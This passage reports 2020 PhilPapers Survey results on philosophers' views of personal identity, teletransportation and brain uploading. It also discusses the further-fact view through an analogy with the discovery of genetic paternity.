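*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, reports the opinions of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives their answers to three relevant questions. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so the percentages do not add up to exactly 100.

| Question | Answers | Number answering |
|---|---|---|
| Personal identity | Psychological view 43.7%, biological view 19.1%, further-fact view 14.9%, other 31.6% | 1,615 |
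| Teletransporter that uses new matter | Survival 35.2%, death 40.1%, other 25.5% | 1,575 |
| Replacing the brain with a digital emulation | Survival 27.5%, death 54.2%, other 18.8% | 1,016 |

More philosophers accept or lean towards the psychological view than think people would survive the teletransporter. Some who favour the view may believe that psychological continuity must come from the normal working of a brain. They may also be less willing to accept the view's consequences than the view itself, as Williams's second story would lead us to expect.

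Respondents were less likely to think a person would survive uploading than teletransportation, probably because uploading raises doubts about consciousness as well as identity. Only 33.0 percent of those who answered a question about consciousness favoured functionalism. A different and smaller group answered the question about uploading, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The survey did not cover lost days, imperfect copies or an original who is still alive.

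According to the further-fact view, identity depends on something beyond the body and psychology, such as a soul. Kent's unusual reason for not dismissing this view is that science might discover a relevant fact nobody has yet thought of. Before genetics, if a mother had had several partners, people could reasonably have said that a child's father was simply the man who acted as the father and was accepted as one. The discovery of DNA's role showed that there was a further fact. Many families reasonably don't care about that fact, but its discovery changed what people could mean when they asked who a child's father was. A scientific theory of consciousness might do the same for the question of whether the woman in the laboratory is Anna.
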